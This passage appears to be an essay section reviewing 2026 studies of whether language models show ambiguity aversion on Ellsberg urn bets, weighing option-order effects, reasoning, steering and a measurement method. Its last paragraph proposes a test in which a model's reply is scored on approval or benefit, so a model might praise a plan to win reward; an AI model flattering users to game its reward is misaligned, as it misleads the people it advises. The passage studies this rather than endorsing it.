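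Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, included such a test among sixteen questions that psychologists had used on people. They had each model choose between Ellsberg's two urns for a $20 bet on red, and then again for a $20 bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times and chose the known urn for both colours every time.

The result doesn't prove that the models are ambiguity averse. They had to pick an urn and had no option to report indifference. An expected-utility agent that assigned both urns a one-half chance of winning could break the tie in favour of the known urn without violating any axiom. Making the known bet slightly worse, as Kuzmics and colleagues did with people, would avoid this problem. The published prompt in Bini's study also lists the known urn first for both colours, so a model that always took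 the first option would give the same answers. Ellsberg's urns were also very likely in the models' training data, so the models may have repeated a familiar answer.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small open models and randomized the order of the options. In a sample question, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won $30. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people usually do. One version of Olmo3-7B largely followed the order of the options, which made it seem neutral at first.

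Random ordering removes one weakness of Bini's test, but the sample question pays only on red. A model that thought red was less likely than black in the unknown urn would choose the known urn even if it were not ambiguity averse. The two studies cover different models, so neither fully makes up for the other's weakness.

Reasoning before answering did not remove the pattern. When Tak and colleagues let models reason first, the models closely followed expected value on bets with known odds, but some still strongly preferred the known urn. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which tested 20 models on risky choices but not ambiguous ones, also found that reasoning models came closer to maximizing expected payoffs than conversational models and were less affected by the order of the options. The order effect in conversational models makes the fixed order in Bini's prompt more worrying, because the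 models given that prompt came from 2023 and 2024. Results for those models and for small open ones may not apply to the most capable systems of late 2026.

#### Attitudes that nobody chose

If the models' preference for known urns is real, their developers probably did not choose it as a decision rule. Across the six questions about preferences, Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models gave less rational and more human-like answers than older ones. On questions about beliefs, such as how sample size affects reliability, advanced models were more rational. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may have made models imitate human preferences, but they did not test this.

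Telling a model to behave as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that a short instruction will give a model a particular attitude to ambiguity.

Irrelevant influences can also change a model's attitude to ambiguity. When Tak and colleagues shifted some models' internal activity in a direction associated with sadness, Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B became less averse to the unknown urn, as sad people do in some studies. Asking Qwen3-4B to act sad, however, made it slightly more averse. A designer would want an agent's caution to depend on the evidence and the stakes, not on an emotional tone that a user could introduce.

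Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a measure of how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility and tries it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using choices about urns and insurance claims. His statistical model assumes that the agent ranks options by expected utility, with some randomness, so he does not use it to test for ambiguity aversion. He treats maxmin as a plausible standard of good choice in its own right and notes that one could build a similar measure for it. In simulations, the method estimated the agent's consistency fairly precisely but could barely separate its beliefs from its utilities. An auditor with a realistic number of choices might therefore see that a system is cautious without being able to tell whether its beliefs or its utilities are the reason.

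All of these urn tests measure choices about the chance of winning money. A test closer to the assistant's problem would tell a model that its reply will be scored on either approval or benefit, and give it the values of praise, criticism and the default. In one version, a fair coin would decide which standard applies. In the other, the model would not know how the standard was chosen. A model would show ambiguity aversion about its reward if it praised the plan in the first version and gave the default in the second, and did the same when the tester swapped the two standards and made the default slightly worse.
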